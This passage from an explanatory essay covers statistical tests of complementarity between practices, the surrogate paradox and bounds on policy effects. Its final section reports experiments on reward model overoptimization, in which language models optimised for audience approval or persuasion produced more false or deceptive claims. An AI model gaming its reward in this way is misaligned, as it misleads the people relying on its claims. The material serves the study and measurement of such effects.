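Interactions are much harder to detect than the effects of single practices. Suppose the company divides N factories equally among the four combinations, and profit per worker has a standard deviation of σ within each. Each of the four averages has a variance of 4σ²/N. The estimated interaction is the sum of two of these averages minus the sum of the other two, so its variance is 16σ²/N and its standard error is 4σ/√N. The main effect of the machines is the difference in average profit per worker between factories with them and factories without them, and its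 standard error is only 2σ/√N.

In the example, the main effect of the machines is 2, the average of 1.5 and 2.5, and the interaction is half as large. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error. If σ is 10, this takes 784 factories for the main effect and 12,544 for the interaction, 16 times as many. The interaction's standard error is twice as large, which multiplies the required sample by four, and its half-sized effect multiplies it by four again.

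A trial with 784 factories would find a significant interaction only about 11% of the time, and its estimate would have the wrong sign almost a quarter of the time. An evaluator who finds no significant interaction in a trial of that size has therefore learned very little about whether the practices are complements.

### Many practices at once

With more practices, the investigator must check each pair under every setting of the others, which gives n(n−1)/2 × 2ⁿ⁻² inequalities for n practices. There is 1 inequality for two practices, 6 for three, 24 for four and 11,520 for ten. With four practices, each pair has four interactions, one for each setting of the other two. Each interaction is estimated from only a quarter of the data, so its standard error is twice that of the pair's average interaction. If all 24 interactions were zero, tests at the 5% level would still produce 1.2 false positives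 on average.

Researchers usually avoid this by estimating one interaction for each pair, so ten practices need only 45 estimates. This assumes that the interaction between two practices does not depend on the other eight. *Is submodularity testable?* (Seshadhri and Vondrák, 2010) gives an example where that assumption fails. Its function is submodular except in one place, so the function's negative is supermodular except there. With twelve practices, the interaction between two particular practices in the negated function is 2d − 1, where d is the number of the other ten practices on which a firm departs from one specific pattern. The interaction averages 9 over all 1,024 settings of those ten practices, but it is −1 for a firm that follows the pattern exactly, so the two practices are substitutes there and complements everywhere else.

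A random check of one interaction is very unlikely to find this violation. But repairing it requires changing more than one value, because each change disturbs neighbouring inequalities. Seshadhri and Vondrák prove that on the order of 2ⁿᐟ² values must change.

They also asked how many plans a tester must examine to recognise a function that is far from submodular. They call a function ε-far if at least a fraction ε of its values would have to change to make it submodular. Their tester picks random sets of four plans that differ only in two practices, and rejects the function if any set violates the inequality. For a fixed ε, it needs at most 2 raised to a multiple of √n log n sets. This number grows more slowly than the total number of plans, 2ⁿ, but much faster than any power of n.

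Palit and Yoshida (2026), in *Submodularity Is Barely Testable*, proved that no tester can do much better. When ε is below one in a hundred million, every tester must examine at least 2^(√n/5) values, even if it can choose each plan based on earlier answers and err in either direction. Changing the sign of the function gives the same result for supermodularity. The bound is only 4 values for 100 practices, but over a million for 10,000 and over a trillion for 40,000. It therefore matters less to a manager with a dozen practices, whose difficulty is noisy data, than to software that searches over thousands of yes-or-no options.

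The difficulty also depends on counting how many values are wrong and ignoring by how much. In Palit and Yoshida's construction, a submodular function and its non-submodular counterpart differ by only 2¹⁻ⁿ, on a quarter of the plans. Blais and Bommireddi (2016), in *Testing submodularity and other properties of valuation functions*, instead measure distance by the size of the errors, for functions with values between 0 and 1. The number of values a tester needs then depends on the chosen tolerance but not on n. This helps if small violations do not matter. But a function can be close to supermodular on average and still have a large violation among a few plans, and an optimiser may choose those plans because they have the highest values. An investigator who wants to predict an optimiser's choices should therefore focus the checks on plans near the current and expected optima.

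### The adoption test

Most data come from firms that chose their own practices. If complementarity affects those choices, it should leave a trace in them. Masschelein and Moers (2020), in *Testing for Complementarities between Accounting Practices*, derive both tests from one objective. In a simplified form, a firm chooses the delegation of decisions, x₁, and the use of accounting-based incentives, x₂, to maximise

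(c₁z + ε₁)x₁ + (c₂z + ε₂)x₂ + βx₁x₂ − (x₁² + x₂²)/2.

The variable z is a feature of the firm's environment that researchers observe, such as how uncertain its market is, and c₁ and c₂ measure the strength of its effects. The terms ε₁ and ε₂ are parts of the returns to each practice that the firm knows but researchers do not. The practices are complements if β is positive.

The best level of delegation is x₁ = c₁z + ε₁ + βx₂. Suppose the unobserved returns are independent. If β is zero, delegation and incentives are uncorrelated among firms with the same z. If β is 0.25 and the unobserved returns are also equally variable, the correlation between the two practices at a given z is 2β/(1 + β²), or about 0.47. The adoption test checks for this correlation and needs no data on profits.

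Controlling for z is essential. If an uncertain market makes both delegation and incentives worthwhile, they will occur together even when neither affects the return to the other.

The adoption test needs firms that choose well, because otherwise their choices don't reflect the interaction, while the performance test needs firms that choose at random or make mistakes. Masschelein and Moers point out that if every firm chooses the optimum, differences in profit reflect only differences in the firms' circumstances. Researchers would then never see what a firm would have earned with the wrong combination.

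### When researchers cannot see the returns

The adoption test can mislead because the unobserved returns may be correlated. If β is zero but ε₁ and ε₂ have a correlation of 0.47, the practices are as correlated as in the example with complementarity. If β is 0.25 and the unobserved returns have a correlation of −0.47, the practices are uncorrelated and the test does not detect the complementarity. This problem arises in the first section's example, where researchers with large grants wrote both more papers and better ones.

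Adding performance data does not necessarily help. *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design* (Athey and Stern, 1998) shows that unobserved returns can bias several common tests, and that under some conditions different tests can be biased in the same direction. The sign of the bias depends on whether the practices are complements and on how the unobserved returns are correlated.

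Both tests can indicate a complementarity that does not exist. For example, suppose 80 firms can adopt two practices that do not interact, and each firm adopts a practice only if that practice is profitable.

| Number of firms | Return to first practice | Return to second practice | Adopts | Gain in profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 3 | Both | 6 |
| 10 | 1 | −1 | First only | 1 |
| 10 | −1 | 1 | Second only | 1 |
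| 30 | −1 | −1 | Neither | 0 |

The first 30 firms might have excellent managers, who get more out of any practice. The performance test then gives an interaction of 6 + 0 − 1 − 1 = 4, although the true value is zero, and the adoption test gives a correlation of 0.5. Both results come from the quality of the managers, so their agreement does not confirm that the practices are complements.

The bias can also run the other way. Suppose adopting both practices adds 1.5 to the sum of their separate returns, and each separate return is equally likely to be 3, −1 or −3, independently of the other. A firm with returns of 3 and −1 adopts both, because the extra 1.5 outweighs the loss of 1. A firm with returns of 3 and −3 adopts only the first. Firms that adopt both gain 4.83 on average, firms that adopt one gain 3, and the rest gain nothing. The performance test gives 4.83 − 6 = −1.17, which makes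 the complements look like substitutes. Complementarity causes this error by leading some firms with a poor return on one practice to adopt both. The adoption test gives the correct sign here, with a correlation of 0.55, because the unobserved returns are independent.

### How often the tests fail in simulations

Masschelein and Moers compared the tests on simulated firms, for which they knew the true interaction. Each firm tried random combinations of two practices and kept the most profitable, so more tries brought it closer to its optimum. They generated 1,000 samples of 300 firms for each case, with β equal to 0.25 or zero. The table gives the share of samples with a significant result when the observed environment affects only one practice. The performance test is the full version, which includes squared terms for the practices and their interactions with z.

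| Tries per firm | Adoption test, β = 0.25 | Performance test, β = 0.25 | Adoption test, β = 0 | Performance test, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 100% | 4% | 15% |
| 4 | 100% | 99% | 6% | 17% |
| 8 | 100% | 81% | 3% | 16% |
| 16 | 100% | 45% | 4% | 17% |
| 32 | 100% | 17% | 4% | 14% |
| 64 | 100% | 6% | 5% | 14% |

The performance test is better at detecting complementarity only when firms have tried just two combinations. It also produces false positives about three times as often as a 5% test should. Unobserved differences in returns make profits vary more at some levels of the practices than at others. Ordinary standard errors ignore this, so Masschelein and Moers recommend more robust estimation methods.

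The version that most accounting researchers use performs worse because it leaves out the squared terms and the interactions with the environment. When the environment affects both practices, the product x₁x₂ picks up some of the omitted effects, and false positives reach 48% in the simulations. More data would not fix this, because the estimate is biased.

For yes-or-no practices, both tests have about the right rate of false positives but are less powerful. With two tries, the performance test detects the interaction in 54% of samples and the adoption test in 27%. With 16 tries, the performance test detects it in 10% and the adoption test in 99%.

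Masschelein and Moers conclude that researchers without experimental data should usually prefer the adoption test. They identify one clear exception, in which most firms should fully adopt both practices even without an interaction. When 64% of firms were in this position, the adoption test produced false positives in up to 37% of samples. The formula for the best x₁ assumes that a firm can adjust it in either direction, but these firms are already at the upper limit.

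The simulations provide only limited reassurance about unobserved returns. Masschelein and Moers added a hidden factor that raised the return to one practice and lowered the return to the other. In the strongest case, with 32 tries, false positives rose to 12% for the adoption test and 21% for the performance test. But if this factor varied as much as the observed one, the correlation between the unobserved returns was only about −0.08, far from the 0.47 needed to imitate a complementarity of 0.25. The preference for the adoption test therefore applies to studies that have already measured nearly everything that affects both practices, which is difficult for factors such as good management.

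### Shifting one practice from outside

Athey and Stern solve this by finding variables that change the return to a practice but are unrelated to the unobserved returns. Suppose a government sets a subsidy for delegation without regard to firms' circumstances. In the model above, each unit of subsidy raises x₁ by 1/(1 − β²) and changes x₂ by β/(1 − β²), so incentives fall if β is negative. If β is 0.25, delegation rises by 1.07 and incentives by 0.27. Dividing the change in x₂ by the change in x₁ gives β, however strongly the unobserved returns are correlated.

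This uses Topkis's theorem in reverse, inferring the sign of the interaction from how a choice responds. A reward that pays only for the score is such a shifter. In the earlier quadratic example with γ = 0.5, raising θ from 1 to 2 increased measured effort by 1.33 and the other attribute by 0.67. A university that randomly varied the payment per paper, while temporarily recording the significance of the work, could estimate the interaction from the ratio of the change in significance to the change in the number of papers.

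Athey and Stern propose estimating the adoption and productivity equations together, with outside shifters for the practices. This allows a further check, because if firms maximise profit, the same interaction must appear in their profits and in their choices. If the two estimates disagree, either the firms are not maximising profit or something is missing from the model.

Hong, Kueng and Yang, in *Estimating Management Practice Complementarity Between Decentralization and Performance Pay*, apply the idea to a nationally representative sample of Canadian firms. They use the progressivity of income tax, which differs between regions, as the shifter for performance pay. A steeply progressive tax takes a larger share of pay in a good year, which makes variable pay less attractive. They find that performance pay and decentralised decision-making are complements. When firms adopt performance pay,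 principals pass decisions to employees, mainly managers.

The comparison is valid only if regional taxes affect decentralisation through performance pay alone. This could fail if, for example, high earners who are good at making decisions avoid regions with progressive taxes. Hong and colleagues also find that firms with performance pay outsource more, have fewer layers of hierarchy and make more use of total quality management, so some of the shift in decision-making may come through these other changes. As in the earlier example of writing, depth and breadth, the total response can even have a different sign from the interaction between two practices. We need the total response to predict the effect of a reward and the separate interactions to explain it.

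A subsidy can also mislead by enlarging the firm's budget, so the experimenter must hold resources fixed or vary them separately, as with rewards.

### Several equilibria

When optimisers respond to one another, even a perfectly random shifter can give the wrong answer. Echenique and Komunjer (2005), in *Testing Models with Multiple Equilibria by Quantile Methods*, illustrate this with a limit on Japanese car exports, which they treat as a tax on the foreign producer. A foreign firm and a domestic firm each want to charge more when the other does. The example has three equilibria, and the table gives the domestic firm's price in each.

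| Equilibrium | Price before | Price after |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 2.03 | 2.07 |
| Middle | 2.73 | 2.62 |
| Highest | 3.12 | 3.20 |

Because the tax and the price are complements, the tax raises the lowest and highest equilibria, but it lowers the middle one. If markets settle at the middle equilibrium 60% of the time and at each of the others 20% of the time, the average price falls by about 0.05. A regression on average prices would then suggest that the tax lowers prices. Echenique and Komunjer note that an earlier study of the export limit found a negative effect, and they suggest that multiple equilibria may explain it.

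Echenique and Komunjer test for complementarity using very high and very low outcomes instead of the average. They assume the outcome Y satisfies r(Y, X) = U, where X is the policy, U is an unobserved disturbance and r is an unknown function. For given values of X and U, several values of Y may satisfy the equation, and each is an equilibrium. Complementarity means that r rises with X, which makes the lowest and highest equilibria rise. A quantile of Y is the value below which a given share of outcomes falls. Echenique and Komunjer prove that, under certain conditions, all sufficiently high quantiles also rise with X. An analogous result holds for sufficiently low quantiles. The investigator need not know r or how markets settle on an equilibrium, as long as the lowest and highest equilibria each have some chance of occurring.

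The reason is that extreme outcomes are much more likely near an extreme equilibrium. Suppose the highest equilibrium rises from 0 to 1 and the outcome equals the equilibrium plus a standard normal error. The ratio of the probability of an outcome above t when the equilibrium is 1 to that probability when it is 0 grows without limit as t rises. For large enough t, this ratio outweighs any fall in the probability of the highest equilibrium. One version of the theorem requires the tail of the error to shrink in this way. Kwa and colleagues needed the error to have the same property for selection to improve an attribute without limit.

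The rise may appear only very far into the upper tail. Suppose that markets always settle at the highest equilibrium before the policy but do so only 10% of the time afterwards, and that the other equilibria are much lower. The rise then appears only in about the top 0.8% of outcomes before the policy. If markets settle at the highest equilibrium only 1% of the time afterwards, it appears only in about the top one in two million. Echenique and Komunjer warn that outliers can distort the test, and they recommend it for policies that take only a few values, with many observations of each. The test also fails if the disturbance U systematically moves against the policy, because changes in U can then cancel the rise in the extreme equilibria.

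Another weakness is that the theorem's conditions on the tails can make the high quantiles rise even without complementarity. Besides restricting the disturbance, the theorem assumes that at very high outcomes a higher X continues to raise r by some minimum amount. This is enough to produce the rise, whatever happens elsewhere. Suppose the outcome without a policy is standard normal. The policy lowers every outcome below 2 by 1 and raises every outcome above 3 by 1, and its effect changes steadily in between. It lowers 99.4% of outcomes and raises only the top 0.6%. The highest quantiles still rise, so an investigator who looked only at them would wrongly conclude that the policy and the outcome are complements throughout the range. If the high quantiles did not rise, that would be evidence against the assumptions taken together, but the investigator could not tell which one was false.

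### A test based only on choices

Lazzati, Quah and Shirai (2023), in *An ordinal approach to the empirical analysis of games*, avoid conditions on tails by testing single crossing directly. Their method requires no profit data and assumes no particular formula for profits. It also allows for multiple equilibria without assuming which one the players choose.

In their main example, two firms in each of many markets each decide whether to enter. The hypothesis is that two yes-or-no features of a market encourage the second firm to enter by making entry more profitable, while a rival's entry discourages each firm. The firms' entry decisions are therefore substitutes, but reversing the order of one firm's choices turns the game into one of complements, as before. The table gives the share of markets with each outcome, in twelfths.

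| Features present | Neither enters | Only first enters | Only second enters | Both enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Second feature | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| First feature | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

One easily checked implication is that the share of markets with two entrants cannot fall when a feature is added. If both firms enter a market with neither feature, each finds entry worthwhile despite the other's presence. Adding a feature makes entry more attractive to the second firm and does not directly affect the first firm's profits, so both must still enter. Here the share rises from 2 to 3 or 4.

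The full test covers how the same pair of firms would behave in all three situations. Each situation has four possible outcomes, so there are 4³ = 64 possible patterns of behaviour. Lazzati and colleagues first discard every pattern that contradicts the hypothesis, such as one in which both firms enter without the feature and neither enters with it. They then use linear programming to check whether some mixture of the remaining patterns reproduces the observed shares. A mixture of seven patterns reproduces the shares in the table, so the hypothesis passes.

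The same data would contradict a standard model that adds a fixed amount to the second firm's profit for each feature and a random term for everything else. In the table, the first feature raises the share of markets with two entrants by 2 and the second raises it by 1, so the first must be worth more. But the first feature lowers the share with no entrant by 1 and the second lowers it by 2, so the second must be worth more. The contradiction comes from assuming that one feature is worth more than the other to every firm, not from the signs of the interactions. An investigator who relied on the standard model could therefore reject single crossing for the wrong reason.

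The test assumes that the distribution of profit functions is the same in all three situations, so unobserved returns are again a problem. If firms in markets with a feature differ from firms in other markets in ways that researchers cannot see, the comparison of shares is invalid.

The logic is simplest for one optimiser and one yes-or-no choice. Suppose a university assigns paper quotas to its researchers at random, so that those under each quota are alike on average, and records who works deeply. If a higher quota never makes deep work stop being worthwhile for any researcher, the share who work deeply cannot fall as the quota rises, apart from sampling error. A fall would refute the hypothesis, but a rise would not prove that it holds for everyone. If the higher quota leads 30% of researchers to start working deeply and 10% to stop, the share rises by 20 percentage points and the data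 pass the test, even though the hypothesis is false for 10% of researchers.

### What studies of firms have found

Ennen and Richter (2009), in *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, reviewed the empirical research on complementarities in organisations. They searched 80 leading journals from 1988 to 2008, followed up references and asked other researchers for unpublished work. They selected 73 of 1,413 papers because these tested how two or more factors jointly affected some outcome. Over 90% of the selected studies compared firms or other organisations, almost all measured performance at a single point in time, and none was an experiment.

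The findings depended on the method. Forty-four studies tested interactions between a few specific factors, usually with a regression, and their results were mixed. Evidence of complementarity was weakest for organisational policies, practices and structures, and somewhat stronger for resources such as knowledge and technology. The other 29 studies compared whole systems of practices, and almost all found that firms with the complete system performed better.

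Ennen and Richter conclude that complementarities belong to whole systems, so failing to find one between two practices may mean only that the study omitted other parts of the system. The earlier manufacturing example is consistent with this, since adopting one or two of the three practices lost money and adopting all three was profitable. But supermodularity requires every pair to be complements under every setting of the others. If a study reliably finds that two practices are substitutes under one setting of the others, supermodularity fails even if the complete system is beneficial.

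The difference between the two groups of studies may also arise partly because tests of individual interactions have little statistical power. The nine accounting studies that Masschelein and Moers used to calibrate their simulations had a median of 250 observations. In the factory example, even a perfectly randomised trial with 250 factories would detect the interaction only about 7% of the time. If many of the complementarities were real but modest, such studies would produce mixed results.

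Comparisons of whole systems have the opposite weakness, since they can show a gain even when the practices are not complements. If three practices each add 1 to profit and do not interact, firms with all three earn 3 more than firms with none. To show complementarity, researchers must also show that the complete system adds more than the sum of what its practices would add separately. Well-managed firms may also be more likely to adopt every practice and to profit from each, like the first 30 firms in the example above. The nearly unanimous results of the 29 studies are therefore good evidence that firms with complete systems do better, but much weaker evidence that the practices are complements.

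## Checking the link when an attribute is rarely measured

Some attributes take so much work to measure that an investigator can record them for only a few cases. An expert may need days to judge the significance of one paper, and checking every claim a chatbot makes can take longer than the conversation itself. With a few measurements, the investigator can still test either the theory's premise, that the optimiser's objective is supermodular, or its conclusion, that the attribute rises with the weight on the score.

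Two attributes may be complements in the objective even when a fixed budget forces one of them down, and an attribute may rise with θ even though some interaction in the objective has the wrong sign. A test of whether attributes rise with θ covers only the weights, resources and optimisers in the trial. An investigator who has established that the interactions have the right signs can also predict the effect of other weights, provided that the signs stay the same and the theorem's other conditions hold.

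### Testing the premise

The premise concerns the optimiser's own payoff, so an investigator who can observe that payoff in units such as money can use the performance test. Suppose a university randomly assigns researchers to write few or many papers and to work shallowly or deeply. The test adds and subtracts the groups' average payoffs and doesn't require a number for depth, so reviewers only need to say which work is deeper.

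A crude ranking of depth can still make the test show an interaction that does not exist. Suppose the payoff is simply the sum of a paper level (1 for few, 2 for many) and depth. Shallow work has a depth of 1, while the work that reviewers call deep has a depth of 2 among researchers with few papers and 3 among those with many. For researchers with few and many papers respectively, the payoffs are 2 and 3 for shallow work and 3 and 5 for deep work, so the test gives an interaction of 1.

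Part of this test is easier with an AI system, because a reward model can score any answer, including one the optimiser would never choose. An investigator can write four versions of an answer, with few or many claims that are either true or invented, and compare their scores. This comparison only shows whether quantity and accuracy are complements in the reward. Even if they are, they could be substitutes for the optimiser, because it may be easy for a language model to make five accurate claims and hard to make thirty.

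### Testing the conclusion

To test the conclusion, the investigator assigns different weights at random, records everyone's score, and measures the attribute on a random subsample under each weight. Ranking the work by the attribute is again enough to test the direction of the effect. If each optimiser has a single best choice, Topkis's theorem predicts that no optimiser's attribute falls as the weight θ rises, so the share of work at or above any given grade should not fall.

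An average of the grades is less reliable because it depends on the number assigned to each grade. Suppose reviewers grade 20% of papers poor, 60% fair and 20% good under the low weight, and 40%, 20% and 40% under the high one. If the grades count as 1, 2 and 3, the average stays at 2. It rises if good counts as 5 instead of 3, and falls if poor counts as −2 instead of 1. But the share graded at least fair drops from 80% to 60%, which contradicts the prediction regardless of how the grades are numbered.

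The number of papers auditors must check depends mainly on how small a change they need to detect. If about half of all papers are sound, auditors need about 390 papers under each weight for an 80% chance of detecting a change of 10 percentage points at the 5% significance level. For a change of 2 percentage points, they need about 9,800 under each weight.

Adding ratings from a cheaper judge can reduce this number. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had a language model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims and professional fact-checkers rate a subset. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.84. An investigator can average the model's ratings over all the claims, then use the subset to correct that average. At that correlation, the model's ratings account for about 71% of the variation in the fact-checkers'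 ratings, so an efficient correction needs only about 30% as many expert ratings for the same precision.

The investigator must make the correction separately for each weight. Suppose a high weight lowers true accuracy from 80% to 70% but also makes the claims sound more confident, so the cheap judge's estimate stays at 80%. Experts would miss this 10-point error if they checked only the low-weight claims, but would find it if they checked a random subset of each group.

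The optimiser must have no information about which cases the auditors will examine, and its reward must not depend on what they find. Otherwise the attribute becomes part of the score, and the audit no longer shows what happens when the attribute is left out of it. A trial on real people also needs a stopping rule. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* describes a 2026 trial that randomly assigned users to different versions of a dialogue system and tracked markers of distress alongside the rewarded behaviours. A rise in distress or complaints would have ended the experiment.

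If nobody can observe the attribute, neither test is possible. In the quadratic example with γ = 0.5, raising θ from 1 to 2 raises y from 2 to 2.67. If people instead value w = 5 − y, the attribute they value falls from 3 to 2.33, but effort, the score and the optimiser's payoff are the same in both cases. Every model in which the hidden attribute rises has a counterpart like this in which it falls, so no amount of data on rewards, scores and payoffs can distinguish them. That requires either outside knowledge, such as knowing that researchers enjoy significant work, or a measurable quantity that varies with the attribute.

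### Stand-ins and the surrogate paradox

Medical researchers often use such a quantity, which they call a *surrogate endpoint*, because the outcome they care about takes years to appear. A trial may record blood pressure or tumour size instead of survival. A university could similarly use reviewers' quick ratings as a stand-in for significance and check whether a higher θ raises the ratings.

This can give the wrong answer even when the stand-in predicts the outcome well. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that reduced irregular heart rhythms, which are associated with cardiac death. The drug was approved, but later trials found that it was associated with a significantly higher risk of cardiac death. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named this the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment has a positive effect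 on the surrogate and the surrogate has a positive effect on the outcome, yet the treatment has a negative effect on the outcome.

*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) reproduces a numerical example from Chen and colleagues about such drugs, with two kinds of patient whom the doctors cannot tell apart.

| | 30% of patients | 70% of patients |
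|---|---|---|
| Normal rhythm without the drug | 98% | 2% |
| Normal rhythm with the drug | 79% | 99% |
| Survival if the rhythm is abnormal | 0% | 98% |
| Survival if the rhythm is normal | 98% | 99% |

The drug raises the share of patients with a normal rhythm from 30.8% to 93%. Giving everyone a normal rhythm instead of an abnormal one would raise survival by 30.1 percentage points. But the drug lowers survival from 97.4% to 92.5%.

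The drug mostly improves rhythm in patients whose survival hardly depends on it. In the larger group, it raises the share with a normal rhythm by 97 points, but a normal rhythm adds only 1 point to survival there, so overall survival rises by 0.7 points. In the smaller group, it lowers the share by 19 points, and the patients who lose a normal rhythm lose nearly all chance of survival, which lowers overall survival by 5.6 points. Payment per paper could have a similar effect if it improved the ratings of routine work, where a better rating means little, and worsened the few projects on which significance depends.

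In this case the drug affects survival only through the rhythm. Often a treatment also acts by another route. For example, researchers who want more papers might polish their abstracts, which raises the quick ratings, and spend less time checking their results. The stand-in then reflects only part of the effect.

Three conditions together exclude the paradox in both situations. Within every group of people who share the same hidden causes of the stand-in and the outcome, the treatment must not make high values of the stand-in less likely, a higher stand-in must not lower the expected outcome, and the treatment must not lower the expected outcome at any given level of the stand-in. The treatment then cannot lower the average outcome in any group, so it cannot lower the average overall. The drug fails the first condition in the smaller group. VanderWeele (2013) also gave sufficient conditions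 for a stand-in that carries only part of the treatment's effect. Conditions on hidden groups are hard to check because nobody knows which group each person belongs to.

*On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) states a criterion by Wu and others that uses only observable averages. In at least one trial group, treated or untreated, the average outcome must rise with the stand-in. At every level of the stand-in, the average outcome must also be at least as high with the treatment as without it. If the treatment shifts the stand-in upward, these conditions ensure that the average outcome does not fall. The drug fails the second condition because, among patients with an abnormal rhythm, 97% survive without it and only 10% survive with it.

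To check this criterion, the investigator needs data on the outcome under the treatment, and with those data they can estimate the treatment's effect directly. The criterion is therefore most useful for later decisions. A university could measure both ratings and significance in one careful trial, then rely on ratings alone for similar changes in θ.

Yin and colleagues need less information. They assume that the stand-in and the outcome each have two levels and that the treatment affects the outcome only through the stand-in. The investigator observes both the stand-in and the outcome without the treatment, but only the stand-in with it. The investigator also knows from an earlier study that a good level of the stand-in raises the chance of a good outcome by G on average.

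- With the treatment, the chance of a good outcome is at least what it would be if everyone had a good stand-in, minus the share of people whose stand-in is still bad.
- Without the treatment, it is at most what it would be if everyone had a bad stand-in, plus the share of people who have both a good stand-in and a good outcome.
- Subtracting, the effect of the treatment is at least G minus those two shares.

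If G exceeds the sum of the two shares, the paradox is impossible. In the drug example, 7% of patients still have an abnormal rhythm with the drug, and 30.2% have a normal rhythm and survive without it. G would therefore have to exceed 0.372, but it is only 0.301. Yin and colleagues derive a second threshold in a similar way, and meeting either one is enough to rule out the paradox. They also prove that if G meets neither, some process with the paradox could have produced the same data, so no better test exists without further assumptions.

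Averages can also hide harm to individuals. In an example from Ma and colleagues, the treatment harms 23.5% of people even though it worsens nobody's stand-in, a better stand-in worsens nobody's outcome, and the average outcome rises by 3 points. Even a randomised trial cannot generally identify the share of people harmed, because nobody can be observed both with and without the treatment.

### Bounds that assume complementarity

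*Complementarity and Identification* (Twinam, 2018) assumes complementarity instead of testing it, and uses that assumption to narrow the range of possible effects of a policy. Suppose researchers choose whether to accept a bonus for papers and whether to have a mentor, and a quarter of them choose each combination. Reviewers rate the significance of their work from 0 to 1. The average rating is 0.4 with neither, 0.5 with the bonus alone, 0.5 with the mentor alone and 0.8 with both. Because the researchers chose their own combinations, comparing these averages does not give the effect of the bonus.

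Without further assumptions, the bonus could change the average rating of unmentored work by anything from −0.725 to 0.775. These bounds come from setting every unobserved rating to 0 or 1, whichever makes the bound more extreme.

Assuming that the bonus and mentoring are complements lowers the upper bound on the bonus's effect on unmentored work. If a researcher with both the bonus and a mentor is rated 0.8, their rating without the bonus would have been at least 0, so the bonus adds at most 0.8 to their mentored work. If the two are complements, it adds no more than that to their unmentored work. Without the assumption, the limit would be 1. A similar argument for researchers with only a mentor brings the upper bound for the whole group down from 0.775 to 0.6. For the effect of the bonus on mentored work, the lower bound rises from −0.675 to −0.4. We still can't tell from either range whether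 the bonus helps.

These data cannot test the assumption. We observe each researcher's rating under only one of the four combinations of bonus and mentor, and the other three ratings could all equal it. The bonus and the mentor would then have no effect on anyone, which satisfies supermodularity with equality. Twinam notes that an assumption is refuted if no possible values remain between the bounds it implies, but that cannot happen here. The narrower range results from assuming complementarity, so an investigator cannot use it as evidence of complementarity.

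A randomised trial of both policies can show whether they are complements on average, and Twinam regards this as some justification for assuming that they are complements for each person. The assumption could still be wrong, because an average interaction of 1 could come from an interaction of 3 for half the people and −1 for the other half. The sign of the interaction can also differ between groups. Twinam cites a study in which a higher minimum wage strengthened the effect of a tax credit on the labour supply of single mothers but weakened it for people without children. The assumption also concerns the outcome that the investigator records, so it matches the premise of Topkis's theorem only if that outcome is the optimiser's payoff.

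### Experiments that increase the pressure on AI systems

An experimenter can train copies of one AI model under different weights and give them the same cases, which is impossible with people. Most such experiments test the conclusion.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did the early systematic work in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models on the labels. They then used selection or training to get answers that scored well on a proxy, and recorded the gold score, which first rose and then fell.

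Gao and colleagues measured the pressure by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. When they picked the best of n answers, the gain in the gold score followed the curve d(α − βd), where α and β depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores. The experiment tests the conclusion for overall quality, as measured by the gold score, but does not identify which attributes interact. In the main comparison of proxies, they held the size of the answering model and the amount of data fixed, but not computation, since a larger n means generating more answers.

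Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, updated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. The highest gold score each proxy could reach grew roughly in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. Their theory implies that the permitted KL divergence should grow with log M, so a level of pressure that is safe with one dataset may be too high with a smaller one. This too is a test of the conclusion. They used every proxy to select from the same pool of answers, so no optimiser divided effort between attributes, and the result is not evidence of how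 a budget would affect them.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) measured specific attributes that a score leaves out. Two language models, Qwen and Llama, each with about 8 billion parameters, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose between two versions of each message, and the models trained on the winners. In the training method shown below, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. Another language model then checked the messages for falsehoods. The gain in the table is the trained model's win rate against the untrained one, in percentage points above 50.

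| Task and model | Gain in win rate | False messages before | False messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Falsehoods became more common in five of the six cases. In the sixth, Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate, so the same reward moved the omitted attribute in opposite directions in two models. The abstract simplifies these results by pairing a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures come from different training methods. In absolute terms, deceptive pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.60% of all pitches.

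El and Zou test only the conclusion, and only at two points, before and after training. Comparing the trained model with an untrained one also cannot separate the effect of the reward from the effect of further training. Adding a third copy trained on randomly chosen messages could separate them. The model and the number of messages per item stayed the same, but nothing in the design makes truth and appeal compete for a fixed budget.

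Hackenburg and colleagues ran experiments with 76,977 real participants. In one of them, a reward model picked the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn of a political conversation. With the open-weight models, this selection increased persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Participants were randomly assigned to the conditions, so this is good evidence for the direction of the effect at that level of selection. Selection also added about 1.15 claims per conversation, so the amount of information was not held fixed.

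The direction of the link can depend on whether one measures the number of true claims or their share of all claims. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when its instructions emphasised facts and evidence, and fewer than 10 otherwise. With those instructions, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%, but the number of accurate claims roughly doubled and the number of false claims grew even faster.

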